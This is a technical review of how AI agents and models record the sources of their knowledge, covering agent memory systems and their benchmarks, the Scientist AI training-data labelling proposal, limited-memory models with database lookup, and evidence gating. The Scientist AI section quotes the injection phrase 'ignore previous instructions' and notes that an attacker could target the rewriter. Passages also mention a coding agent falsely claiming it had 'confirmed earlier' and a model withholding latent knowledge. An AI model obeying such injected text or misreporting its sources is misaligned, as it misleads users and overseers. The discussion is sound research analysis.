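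The lock also doesn't cover every answer. If a user asks when the Space Needle was built and the classifier decides that the question needs no memory, the agent can answer from its weights without a citation. When the system merges partial answers, it pools their citations, so the final answer may assert a connection that no cited item contains. The model may also correctly cite an item that another model inferred wrongly.

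### Benchmark scores

The main shared test, LoCoMo, has ten long conversations, each spread over many sessions, and 1,540 questions answerable from those conversations. LongMemEval has 500 questions about past sessions with a chat assistant. BEAM-100K has 400 questions on 20 dialogues of about 100,000 tokens each. Language models grade the answers in all the results below.

| System | Test | Score | Best rival in the same paper |
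|---|---|---|---|
| Eywa | LoCoMo | 90.2% | True Memory Pro, 93.0% |
| Eywa | LongMemEval | 88.2% | none given |
| MemIR | LoCoMo | 83.2% | SimpleMem, 81.6% |
| MemIR | BEAM-100K | 48.3 | SimpleMem, 40.7 |
| Agent Zero | LoCoMo | 93.6% | Mem0, 92.5% |
| Agent Zero | LongMemEval | 95.6% | Mastra, 94.9% |

Jin and colleagues report LoCoMo results by category, so the MemIR row shows averages weighted by the number of questions in each category. MemIR did best on single facts and dates, but on questions that combine several facts it scored 70.2%, while a system called NEMORI scored 74.8%. Joshi also reports that Eywa scored 81.5% on a 700-question test called BEAM, a score that is not comparable with the BEAM-100K result.

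Scores from different papers don't reliably show which system is best. Mem0, a widely used memory product, scores 64.6% on the LoCoMo benchmark in Joshi's comparison and 92.5% in Agent Zero's. The papers quote results that used different models, graders and versions, and Joshi warns against using them to rank systems.

Comparisons within a paper are more informative. With Eywa, Qwen3 32B answered 69.1% of LoCoMo questions correctly from notes it had written itself, and 79.7% from notes written by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the model that writes the memory matters a lot. The answering model matters too. In *Agent Zero Memory*, LoCoMo scores range from 81.1% to 93.6% depending on the model. The paper still attributes its results mainly to the memory rather than the model, because eight models scored within 3.4 points of each other on LongMemEval.

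None of these scores measures provenance. An answer gets the same score whether the model found it in memory or already knew it, and a wrong citation doesn't lower the score. Pretrained knowledge helps little with questions about the private lives of the people in LoCoMo, but it would help a great deal with questions about the Space Needle. If a model answered those from its weights without recording that it had, the answer would usually be marked correct.

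### Following the Space Needle through Eywa

Suppose a user tells an agent that runs Eywa: "We took Mum up the Needle on Sunday. Hard to believe it's from the 1962 fair." Eywa stores the remark word for word, and its rules pick out 1962 as a date.

Pretrained knowledge can first enter when the model extracts a fact. The model might propose "The Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair." The year matches a signal and much of the wording overlaps, so the candidate would probably pass the validator. But the model added Seattle, the kind of fair, and the claim that the tower was built for it to what the user said, and Eywa would link the whole sentence to the user's remark. If the model had also added the year, the hard-value test should have caught it.

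Some extraction prompts make a model more likely to add pretrained knowledge to the memories it writes. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) instructs Mem0 to write memories with "complete context" and, where possible, exact dates. The prompt in *PSD* (2026) forbids copying text directly from the conversation. When a model has to turn an incomplete remark into a complete fact in its own words, it is likely to fill the gaps from its weights.

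The model also has to resolve names. Unless the full name came up earlier, it needs pretrained knowledge to interpret "the Needle" as the Space Needle. Eywa's subject test accepts any entity already in its memory, so if the user had once mentioned the Space Needle but this time meant a different Needle, the test could miss the mistake. The stored fact would then be tied to a real source that is about something else.

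Pretrained knowledge can also enter when a system merges facts. Suppose the user later mentions a plaque that dates the tower to 1961. Eywa is meant to keep one active fact for each changeable property of an entity, so it has to determine whether the year on the plaque and the year of the fair describe the same property. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a system that compares the names of two properties numerically and, if their similarity reaches 0.72, asks a language model whether they are the same. The model's answer depends on what it learned in training about the meaning of the words. In *Thinking Ahead* (2026), a model rewrites a group of similar facts as a single fact, which inherits all of their sources. Any detail the model adds while rewriting is therefore attributed to those sources too.

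Eywa's retrieval can select the wrong facts, but it can't add to them. Pretrained knowledge can still enter at the last step, when the model writes its answer. Suppose the user asks how much younger the Space Needle is than the Eiffel Tower, and the model, in advanced mode, answers 73 years. Eywa supplied the Space Needle's date, 1962, but the Eiffel Tower's, 1889, came from the model's weights. Eywa's trace preserves the facts in the prompt, so a careful reader could discover that 1889 was not among them, but the answer doesn't show this. Strict mode tells the model not to add facts from its weights, but Joshi describes no check on whether it complies.

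The answer may then become evidence, because Eywa's evidence can include the assistant's own proposals. Later steps must keep the record of who made each statement to avoid the circular support that Doyle's system guarded against. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a coding agent wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim that had come from a summariser. The paper compares this error to people misremembering where they learned something.

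Most of these additions would be true, and many would be useful, but they cause problems when somebody has to withdraw a source. If the user admits making up the remark about the fair, Eywa can find and remove the stored fact, but this also removes the city, which never depended on the user. If the model turns out to be unreliable about buildings, the owner can't search for the facts it embellished, because those facts link only to users and documents.

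### Whether the history supports the memories

Joshi states that provenance shows that a source supports a claim but does not establish that the claim is true. If a user jokes that the Space Needle dates from 1692, Eywa can store the claim and correctly link it to the joke. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) adds that a memory can be accurate in every record and still mislead an agent once the reasons behind it no longer hold.

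A model can derive a false statement from a true passage, so Wang and colleagues treat "derived from" and "supported by" as separate relations. To find out how often agents make this error, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 unedited memories written by language models, half from LoCoMo conversations and half from HaluMem-Medium, a benchmark for errors in agent memory.

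They compared each memory first with the passages it cited, then with those passages plus up to 12 earlier ones found by keyword search. They split each memory into the claims that had to be true for it to hold. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence that the user moved to Boston, that they had a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. Two model instances labelled every memory independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 96% of a sample.

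The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the memories from LoCoMo and 51% of those from HaluMem. The wider history supplied the missing support in about 60% of these cases, which left 17–21% of all the memories unsupported. An agent that deletes every memory whose cited passages are insufficient would therefore lose some that other passages support.

Liu and Zhao then tested whether language models could screen memories. Of the 391 memories with clear labels, the history supported 313 and either contradicted or failed to support the other 78. Three open-weight models judged each memory from its citations alone, from the wider history, and from the wider history with a list of everything that had to be true.

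| Model | Evidence shown | Unsupported memories kept | Supported memories discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations | 84.6% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 80.8% | 9.9% |
| Qwen | Wider history and list | 76.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemma | Citations | 66.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 76.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Wider history and list | 59.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama | Citations | 83.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama | Wider history | 89.7% | 2.6% |
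| Llama | Wider history and list | 88.5% | 2.6% |

Even the best setup kept 59% of the unsupported memories. More history helped Gemma and Llama recognise sound memories, but it also led them to accept more unsound ones. The three models are modest by current standards, and stronger ones may do better.

A controlled experiment by Liu and Zhao suggests why extra evidence can backfire. They built false memories out of individually plausible facts and scattered those facts across a conversation. Qwen caught only 8.6% of these memories when it judged each as a whole, and 11.4% with the list. Replacing the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length cut acceptance of the false memories from 65–88%, depending on the method, to 0–10%. Making the check more demanding by adding four true statements to the list also cut Gemma's acceptance of sound memories, from 93.3% to 2.6%.

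One of the real memories shows how such errors arise. A man named Tim said that he was learning the violin, and elsewhere that he had been playing the piano for about four months. The stored memory recorded that he had been learning the violin for about four months. Its citations appeared to support this, but the wider history did not. Eywa's validator might well have accepted the memory, since the name, the instrument and the period all appear in the conversation.

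Errors also accumulated as models rewrote their notes. The share of Gemma's memories with altered timing rose from 8.4% at the first extraction to 69.7% at the fourth round of rewriting. Liu and Zhao present this increase only as a description of what happened, because other conditions also changed between rounds. In a separate test, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate on questions that depended on that memory by 84 to 93 percentage points.

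The study doesn't separate details that came from a model's weights from details the model recombined from the conversation. The published examples look mostly like recombination, as one would expect in conversations about private lives. Public facts are harder for a gatekeeper to check against their source because it has probably learned the same facts in training. It may approve the full sentence about Seattle and the World's Fair because the sentence is true, even if the remark about "the Needle" and "the 1962 fair" doesn't support it.

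## Labelling the training data before learning: the Scientist AI proposal

Agent memories can attach a source to what an agent reads after its model has finished training, but not to what the model already knows. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling the training text itself, so that a model, called the Scientist AI, would learn from records of who said what. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it.

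For safety, the Scientist AI proposal calls for a predictor with no aims of its own, because a model that learns to continue human text may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. If the training data contains "a guidebook said that the Space Needle dates from 1962" instead of the bare claim, the model learns to explain the guidebook's statement and is less likely to imitate it. Labelling also preserves the claim's source, which ordinary pretraining discards.

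### What may enter as fact

The design works with statements, meaning sentences that are either true or false of the world. Each statement s has a variable v_s, which equals 1 if s is true and 0 if it is false. "Hello!" is not a statement, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is. Bengio and colleagues call the rewriting "epistemic contextualization". By their definition, it is complete when the wording of every record marks it as exactly one of two kinds:

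- A communication act records that a named agent uttered something, with the source, venue and time.
- A factual observation records a directly measured value, the output of a computation that somebody ran, or a proven statement.

Everything else is labelled a communication act by default. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record contains only the fact that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even if the claim itself is false.

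Factual wording, which has no speaker attached, can also express a hypothesis, such as "The Space Needle dates from 1962". The dataset doesn't contain the hypothesis as an observation, so the model has to infer how probable it is. Statisticians call such an unobserved quantity a latent variable. Users would question the finished model in the same wording, so they would be asking about the tower itself rather than what somebody might say about it.

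The model treats every record in the dataset as true, so the ideal answer gives each one a probability of exactly 1. Later evidence can't lower that probability, as it can for a hypothesis. This does little harm for a communication act, because the record of what was written in a guidebook about the tower is true even if the guidebook was wrong. But if a surveyor misreads an instrument and the height is recorded as a fact, the model has to fit everything else around the mistake. In Doyle's terms the reading is a premise, and in de Kleer's system its label would be {{}}.

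Oddly, the definition requires a source, venue and time only for communication acts, and not for the records that the model can never doubt. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors in these records, and recommend data-quality checks to flag suspicious observations and more caution in the model's answers. A stricter rule that recorded each measurement as an instrument's reading on a given date would help more. "This instrument showed 184 metres on this date" could be true even if the tower is not 184 metres tall.

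### Three sources on the Space Needle

The model's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves after all the evidence has been taken into account:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement being assessed, x is any context supplied with it, and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, a starting distribution over possible causal accounts of the world that favours accounts with short descriptions. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly, so a neural network Q learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when Q equals Pₙ.

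They add a rule for communication acts. When a record has the form "A said s", the truth of s must be among the latent variables that the model uses to explain the record. A trained component called the Explainer proposes these variables and can add others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that runs a podcast on AI, Bengio compared this to a psychologist who tries to understand why somebody said something instead of simply believing it.

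Suppose the dataset has three records about the Space Needle. A city archive and a guidebook date it to 1962, and a travel blog dates it to 1964. Under the rule, the explanation must include two latent variables, one for whether the tower dates from 1962 and one for whether it dates from 1964. The Explainer might add that the blogger confused Seattle's fair with the 1964 New York World's Fair.

The arithmetic is simple if these are the only two possible years and they start out equally likely. Suppose also that the archive gives the right year 95% of the time, the guidebook 80% and the blog 60%, and that the sources are independent. (These numbers are invented for the example. The real model would have to infer each source's reliability from the rest of the data.) The odds in favour of 1962 are then:

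(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 51 to 1

That is a probability of about 98%. The blog lowers it only slightly, because a weak source that gives the wrong year is not very surprising.

If the guidebook copied its date from the archive, its agreement adds no evidence, and the probability falls to 93%. If the model thinks there is an even chance that the guidebook copied, the probability is 95%. Ordinary pretraining has no step that accounts for copying, so repetition makes a claim more probable. Bengio similarly told 80,000 Hours that even if a great many people said the Earth is flat, the model could find that a shared false belief explains their statements better than a flat Earth does.

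This partly addresses the difficulty that Goldman's example of Sally raised for pretrained knowledge, because the Scientist AI would learn each claim along with its publisher's name. It is less clear how well it could detect that one source had copied another. Web pages seldom cite a source for a date, so the model would have to infer the source from similar wording or shared mistakes.

### Sourced data and sourced beliefs

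Every claim by a speaker in this dataset would have a source. It doesn't follow that every belief in the trained model would have one. With the exact posterior, anyone could measure how much a belief depends on a record by leaving the record out and calculating again. For the three independent sources, the results are:

| Records used | Probability of 1962 |
|---|---|
| All three | 98.1% |
| Without the archive | 72.7% |
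| Without the guidebook | 92.7% |
| Without the blog | 98.7% |

This table would be an excellent provenance record because it identifies the archive as the main support and shows how far the belief would weaken without it. But the calculation needs the dataset and the exact posterior, and the trained model contains neither. Q is a neural network that takes a question and returns a number. Its training would still mix the effects of many records into the same weights, so the labels would affect the weights but wouldn't link a belief to its records. The design also neither trains the model to name the documents it learned from nor keeps facts in a database outside the weights.

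A user could ask Q about the records themselves, for example how probable it is that the city archive gave 1962. If the record was in the dataset, the exact posterior would be 1. Q only approximates that posterior, and it infers this answer from its weights like any other. It might return 0.97 because it learned from the record, or because archives usually get such dates right. It could give a similar answer about an archive that never mentioned the tower.

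Conditional questions are more promising. A user could ask for the probability of 1962 given that the archive's date was a guess. In the example, a good approximation would give about 73%, as if the archive's record were missing. An agent could use such questions to find out which beliefs would weaken if a source failed, but only if somebody already suspected the source and knew which beliefs to ask about. De Kleer's labels list the supports without requiring anyone to know either in advance.

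Correcting the model permanently would take another training run, because Bengio and colleagues keep the dataset fixed during training and add later observations only to a larger dataset for a later run. If the archive withdrew its date of 1962, the old record could stay, since the archive did once give that date. A new communication act would record the withdrawal. Doyle's system likewise kept the node for what was written on the page and dropped the belief about the tower.

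### The explanation trace

The Scientist AI can answer in two ways. Q can return a probability directly, with no explanation. Or the Explainer can propose several sets of latent statements, Q can judge whether the statements in each set are true, and the system can average the results:

Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) · Σ Q(y | x, zₖ), with the sum running over K sampled sets

Here zₖ is the k-th set of statements with the truth values drawn for them. The system can return these statements along with its answer, and Bengio and colleagues call the result an explanation trace.

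For the Space Needle, a trace might include the statements that Seattle held a World's Fair in 1962, that the tower opened for the fair, and that the blogger mixed up two fairs. The trace would be useful because a reader could check each statement, but the statements are hypotheses about the world, not training records. A trace resembles one of Doyle's chains of justifications with the premises missing, because it links the tower's date to the fair's date and may stop there. Even if the Explainer proposes "the city archive gave 1962", Q has to estimate whether that is true, and there is the same risk that the source is plausible but invented.

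Bengio and colleagues give some grounds for expecting the stated reasons to support the answer. They argue that a rationale that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion will make the model's probabilities inconsistent with one another, and that training penalises this inconsistency. They describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, with no independent authority about what is true. Because the system averages over several sets, its answer needn't be the conclusion of any single argument in the trace.

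The trace can also be incomplete. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network's hidden layers may hold knowledge that it never expresses in words. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report everything it knows "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge, though it should not lie. A reader of the trace would see reasons that fit the answer, but couldn't rule out unstated reasons that influenced it more.

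### When nearly everything is something somebody said

Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, nearly all text consists of communication acts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that they are usually the only evidence for psychology, history and society. The date of a tower is a matter of history, so the model might never see a factual observation about one. It could then learn an unintended meaning for factual wording, taking "The Space Needle dates from 1962" to mean something like "people generally say that the Space Needle dates from 1962".

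Bengio and colleagues reply that the rule about latent variables gives the model practice with factual wording in every subject. They also expect the intended meaning to win because it explains more of the data with fewer assumptions. One fact about the tower explains guidebooks in several languages, captions on old photographs and the timing of anniversary events. A private meaning that fitted some of these records would tend not to fit others.

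The argument works well against arbitrary misreadings, but "people generally say" is harder to rule out because it predicts most of the same records. The two meanings differ where a popular claim is false, and the model can learn the difference there only if the data also contains evidence against the claim. Bengio and colleagues present their view as an assumption that needs testing. They suggest asking the same question in both wordings, checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and using subjects in which the model saw almost only communication acts. Widespread misconceptions would also be good test cases.

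The design also gives scientific consensus no special status. It treats a published theory as a communication act, and the model weighs the theory against its competitors by how well each fits the direct evidence. This is sensible for provenance, because "scientists agree that s" is itself a claim that somebody made at some time. But the paper is not entirely consistent. Its example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which astronomers inferred from measurements rather than measured directly. The paper also lets the designers assign a factual meaning to some scientific statements. The model would be certain of those statements because a designer chose them, and the definition doesn't require a record of who chose them or why.

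Moral claims cause less trouble, because people who disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false can still agree that a particular person said it. Bengio and colleagues accept that the model is not guaranteed to reach the moral truth, if there is one.

### What would do the rewriting

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve and leave the algorithm to later work. There is so much text that only software could realistically contextualize it.

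A simple program could wrap each document in a sentence stating that a page at a certain address contained the following text on a certain date, without adding any claims of its own about the content. But if a blog quotes a guidebook that quotes the city archive, the wrapper names only the blog. Many pages also have no clear author or date. Applying the rule about latent variables still requires a way to work out which claims a document makes. For example, somebody who writes "Hard to believe it's from the 1962 fair" may be making a claim about the Space Needle, but a reader needs the context to know that.

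A language model could do this work, but it would rely on pretrained knowledge that has no labels. Like the model that extracts facts for Eywa, it might add details that the writer never mentioned. These would enter the training data, and the predictor would treat it as certain that the writer said them. Bengio and colleagues plan not to start the predictor from a pretrained language model, but if such a model writes the predictor's data, the predictor still absorbs some of its knowledge, attributed to other people. An earlier Scientist AI could rewrite the data instead, but its own training data would have needed rewriting too.

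The definition allows records to document this step but doesn't require it. Each record could keep the original words and add that a named model, on a given date, interpreted them as a particular claim. The interpretation would then be a communication act by the rewriter, and the predictor could learn how reliable the rewriter is.

The rewriter would also stay in use after training, because it must contextualize any document the system imports later. Bengio and colleagues expect the labels to help against malicious text, since a command such as "ignore previous instructions" would reach the predictor only as something a source had said. They acknowledge that an attacker could target the rewriter instead.

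So far, this exists only as a design. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the original 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview that names contextualization as a key ingredient, and an experiment on whether language models can detect disturbances to their own activations. None of the three includes a test of contextualization. *Safety from Honesty* leaves empirical validation to future work. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems.

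Bengio and colleagues do suggest an experiment that would take less compute, in which they would train an existing language model further on contextualized data. This could show whether the two wordings keep their separate meanings. But the model would start with everything it had learned from ordinary pretraining. If it then gave 1962 for the Space Needle, the date might have come from the labelled records or from the earlier unlabelled text.

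## Keeping pretrained facts out: Limited Memory Language Models and evidence gating

The Scientist AI would attach a source to each claim in the training text. A Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM) instead learns to look facts up in a database at the points where an ordinary model would recall them from its weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026) describes several small LMLMs that Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues built at Cornell University. An agent that needs a source for every belief could use this approach to keep unsourced facts out of its weights, so that if it never learns the date of the Space Needle, for example, it has no unsourced date to report.

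### Replacing recall with lookup

The database stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. To build it, Zhao and colleagues first had GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, mark the facts in a small set of passages. Because GPT-4o could see each whole passage, it sometimes wrote lookups that were impossible to predict from the preceding text. To filter these out, the researchers trained a second model lightly on the annotations and discarded the tenth of the lookups to which it gave the lowest probability. They then trained a third model on the remaining annotations and used it to annotate the whole corpus. Each annotation adds a triple to the database and a lookup call to the training text, just before the value.

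The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" therefore becomes longer, and the date appears in it twice:

| Part of the annotated sentence | Counts in the loss? | What the model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | Ordinary wording |
| A marker that opens the lookup, "Napoleon", "Birth Date", a marker that requests the value | Yes | When to look something up, and what to ask for |
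| "August 15, 1769" as the database returns it, and a closing marker | No | Nothing |
| "August 15, 1769" from the original sentence | Yes | To repeat the returned value |

The training loss is the usual one with a switch added at each position:

L(θ) = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ), with the sum running over every position t

Here θ stands for the model's weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the earlier ones. The switch mₜ is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker, and 1 everywhere else.

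Suppose, for simplicity, that the date is a single token and that the model would give it a probability of 0.001 without help. Ordinary training would add −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss, and the gradient would move the weights towards remembering the date. In the annotated sentence, the returned date adds nothing to the loss. The second copy does count, but the date already appears a few tokens earlier. If the model gives the second copy a probability of 0.95, it adds only about 0.05, so memorising the date would reduce the loss very little.

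When the finished model writes a lookup call, software scores how similar the call's entity and relation are to those in the database, so "Birthday" can match "Birth Date". If the best match scores at least 0.6, the software inserts the value; otherwise it inserts "unknown". For example, a model writing about the Space Needle would look up its opening year and get 1962, which is then contextual knowledge.

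### How well lookup works

Zhao and colleagues trained on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which yielded 54.6 million triples about 9.5 million entities. They built models of four sizes, from 124 million to 382 million parameters, and trained a standard model of each size on the same text without lookups.

They first compared perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lookup lowered perplexity from 7.7 to 6.3 for the largest model, and by an average of 1.98 across the four model sizes. The models wrote their own queries in this test, but the experimenters fixed where lookups occurred, so the result doesn't reflect mistakes about when to look something up.

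Three further tests measured factual accuracy. FactScore measures the share of statements in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a factual sentence. The PopQA questions used here are about people and things whose Wikipedia pages get few views.

| Model | Parameters | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
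| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 21.1 | 47.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

The LMLM came close to Llama 2, a model 18 times its size, on two tests and easily beat it on the third, but only the LMLM could consult a database. A standard 355-million-parameter model given Wikipedia passages in its prompt scored 75.8 on T-REx, against 58.7 for an LMLM of that size, though the LMLM stayed ahead on the other two tests. The researchers also forced the LMLM to do a lookup at the blank in T-REx and made its lookups more likely in FactScore.

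Lookup requires more computation in training and slows generation. Annotating the corpus took about 1.5 times as much computation as training the standard 382-million-parameter model, although the annotated corpus can be reused to train many models. Training the LMLM took 1.7 times as much computation as training the standard model, and generating each token took 2.2 times as long.

### Deleting a fact and deleting a source

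A database makes withdrawal much easier, at least for single facts. TOFU, a benchmark for forgetting, has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The aim is to remove 5% of this material and leave a model statistically indistinguishable from one that never trained on it. A p-value above 0.05 counts as success. Zhao and colleagues deleted the relevant database entries, and their two LMLMs reached p-values of 0.31 and 0.70 with no loss of general usefulness. Of six methods that adjust the weights instead, only one passed, with a p-value of 0.14, and its usefulness score fell from 0.60 to 0.45.

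The test was favourable because it assumed that the database contained all the invented facts. The date of a real tower appears in many documents and wordings, and the annotator may miss some of these mentions.

Withdrawing a belief should also change the conclusions drawn from it. On 1,000 questions that each required a chain of facts, some of which had been altered in the database, an LMLM gave the right new answer 69.6% of the time. The best competing method reached 61.8% with a larger model. This is encouraging, but the LMLM still got about three in ten answers wrong even though the benchmark supplied a perfect database, whereas a truth maintenance system would update every recorded conclusion.

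The original design moves facts out of the model's weights but doesn't record their sources. Zhao and colleagues describe each database entry as an entity, a relation and a value, with no field for the article it came from. If one article about the Space Needle turns out to be a hoax, the owner can delete the tower's date but can't query the database for everything the article supplied.

The successor model, described in *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), fixes this. It stores an exact stretch of text from the training corpus as each value and ties each entry to its source document. Its predecessor wrote queries in words, but this model uses its internal state at the lookup marker as the query, and the software returns the closest entry. Wikipedia yielded about 240 million entries. A 360-million-parameter version trained on web text correctly answered 21.7% of a set of hard factual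 questions, compared with 1.3% for a standard model with the same training.

An entry in this database can give an agent a contributing source for a fact in the model's training data, which ordinary pretraining can't do. The software returns only one entry, so the record lists one article even if fifty give the date. If the owner deletes that article's entries, the next lookup may return 1962 from another article. Doyle's system would likewise keep a belief that had a second justification. But if the second article copied the first, a mistake would remain after the deletion.

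Other designs get their sources differently. *Search From the Start* (2026) trains a model during pretraining to search for passages and base its writing on them. *KARLA* (2026) is for users who already have a database and so may know where its entries came from.

### What stays in the weights

An LMLM still has a great deal of pretrained knowledge. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, on the project web page *LMLM*, assign specific facts such as birth dates to the database and leave common knowledge in the weights. The database format alone would force some such division, because some knowledge that is useful to an agent, such as "A phone dropped from the top of the Space Needle will break", has no obvious entity, relation and value.

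Feldman and colleagues instructed their annotator to mark the date of the Battle of Gettysburg, but not that Paris is the capital of France or that the Earth orbits the Sun. It should also leave unmarked dictionary definitions and anything a reader could infer from common sense, such as that silk is soft or that firefighters put out fires. The model learns the unmarked facts in the ordinary way, with no source. Bengio and colleagues gave the Earth's orbit as an example of a verified fact, but here it gets no record because everybody knows it.

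The model must also keep some specific facts, such as which tower people call "the Needle". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs some factual knowledge to write a good query.

Other facts stay in the weights by accident. Feldman and colleagues checked their annotators' work on 25 Wikipedia articles and found that the annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts. That rate is low, but across all of Wikipedia it would let several million factual statements into the weights unmarked.

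Both teams switched off the database and tested the models again to measure what the weights retain. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Test | Database on | Database off | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382 million | T-REx | 58.1 | 38.5 | 52.0 |
| LMLM, 382 million | FactScore | 31.9 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| LMLM, 124 million | FactScore | 20.6 | 14.9 | 10.7 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million, web text | TriviaQA | 36.9 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
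| Co-LMLM, 360 million, web text | PopQA | 50.6 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million, web text | FactScore | 33.3 | 16.2 | 11.9 |

Both papers emphasise the large drop from the third column to the fourth, which shows that the models rely on their databases. To see whether they also memorise less than ordinary models, we have to compare the fourth column with the fifth, and that evidence is mixed. The scores on T-REx and on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, are well below those of the standard models, as expected if facts have moved out of the weights. On PopQA the difference is small, probably because small standard models know little about obscure subjects anyway. On FactScore, two of these three models score higher without their databases than the standard models do.

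Some right answers are lucky guesses from context, so these scores overstate how much the model has memorized. Switching off the database also disrupts a model that has learned to depend on it, which may lower its scores even for facts it has memorized. The training loss on the looked-up values is more direct evidence. When Zhao and colleagues trained on TOFU's invented authors, this loss fell quickly under ordinary training and stayed high with the mask.

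A lookup in the text doesn't guarantee that the next words came from the database. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter LMLM requested the year he joined a club. The database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "2013". It then requested a manager's name, received "Japan national team", and wrote "Shinji Ono". A log of these lookups would show a database entry beside each claim, even though the year and the manager's name must have come from the weights. Such cases may be rare with better retrieval. Of 45 wrong answers that Feldman and colleagues examined, 32 came from retrieving a wrong entry and one came from misusing a correct entry.

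Both models also keep generating text when a lookup fails. The original continues after the word "unknown", and Co-LMLM falls back on its weights if no entry reaches a similarity of 0.7. Feldman and colleagues chose this fallback so that the model could still answer when the database had no entry. An agent that needs a source for every belief would have to switch it off.

### A rule against unsourced claims

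*The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes forbidding that kind of fallback. It argues that models have written a growing share of training text, which makes a model's weights unreliable evidence of where a fact came from. Under its proposal, a system in a factual setting should make a claim only if identified documents entail it, and should otherwise abstain. The paper calls this design a "separation of powers", because the model may propose a claim but a separate component has to authorise it.

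The system may state a claim only if at least one identified, accessible document entails it. MemIR, the memory with typed units, has a constraint that looks similar but requires only that a cited passage exist.

The paper also proposes a Parametric Leakage Ratio to measure how many factual claims get out without such support. The natural way to calculate it is:

PLR = (number of factual claims in the output for which S(c) is empty) / (number of factual claims in the output)

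Suppose an agent has a page that dates the Space Needle to 1962 and nothing on the Eiffel Tower. It writes that the Space Needle dates from 1962, that the Eiffel Tower dates from 1889, and that the Space Needle is therefore 73 years younger. Two of the three claims lack support, so the ratio is 2/3. Adding a page that dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889 would reduce the ratio to 0, because the two pages together entail the difference. Deleting the last two claims would also reduce it to 0, so the ratio means little without a count of how many questions the system answered.

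Defined this way, the ratio measures missing support, which is only loosely related to leakage from the weights. A model may produce an unsupported claim by misreading a document, as when the agent memory mixed up Tim's violin with his piano. A claim can also come from the weights and still have support. Abbas and colleagues found that, among the cited claims they could classify from one 7-billion-parameter model, 8.2% came from its weights. The gate would let through any of these that the cited passage happened to entail.

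This hardly matters for checking a belief, because a supporting source is enough. The gate also handles withdrawn sources rather well. If the system checks a claim each time before making it, the gate will no longer accept a discredited page as support, however the model came to propose the claim. Weighing evidence is harder, because the gate could accept a false date on the basis of a single page written by another model. The concern about machine-written text therefore applies to the documents as much as to the weights.

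The gate can't guarantee that the weights had no influence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that even a model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct or supplement it from its weights, and nobody can rule this out without assuming that the weights hold no relevant information beyond what is in the report. Its experiments use fictional worlds that no model could have learned about in pretraining. A gate would catch some of these additions, but the weights would still affect which claims the model proposed and which it left out.

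### The price in lost answers

The number of right answers a gate blocks depends on how many questions the documents cover and how often the model would have been right about the others. Suppose the documents answer 70 of 100 questions, and the model would get 60% of the remaining 30 right from its weights. The gate then blocks 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so it is worth having if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the model were right 95% of the time, the gate would block 19 right answers for every wrong one, and a wrong answer would have to be more than 19 times as harmful. That may well be true of a drug dose (healthcare is one of the position paper's examples), but it is hardly true of the date of a tower.

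Coverage can be low even when the database and the questions come from the same encyclopedia. Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 T-REx examples and found an exact match for 64%. The database lacked the fact in 10%, and in another 18% the unfinished sentence gave too little context for a good query. A system that refused whenever it lacked an exact match would have declined more than a third of the examples, including some it would have answered correctly from its weights.

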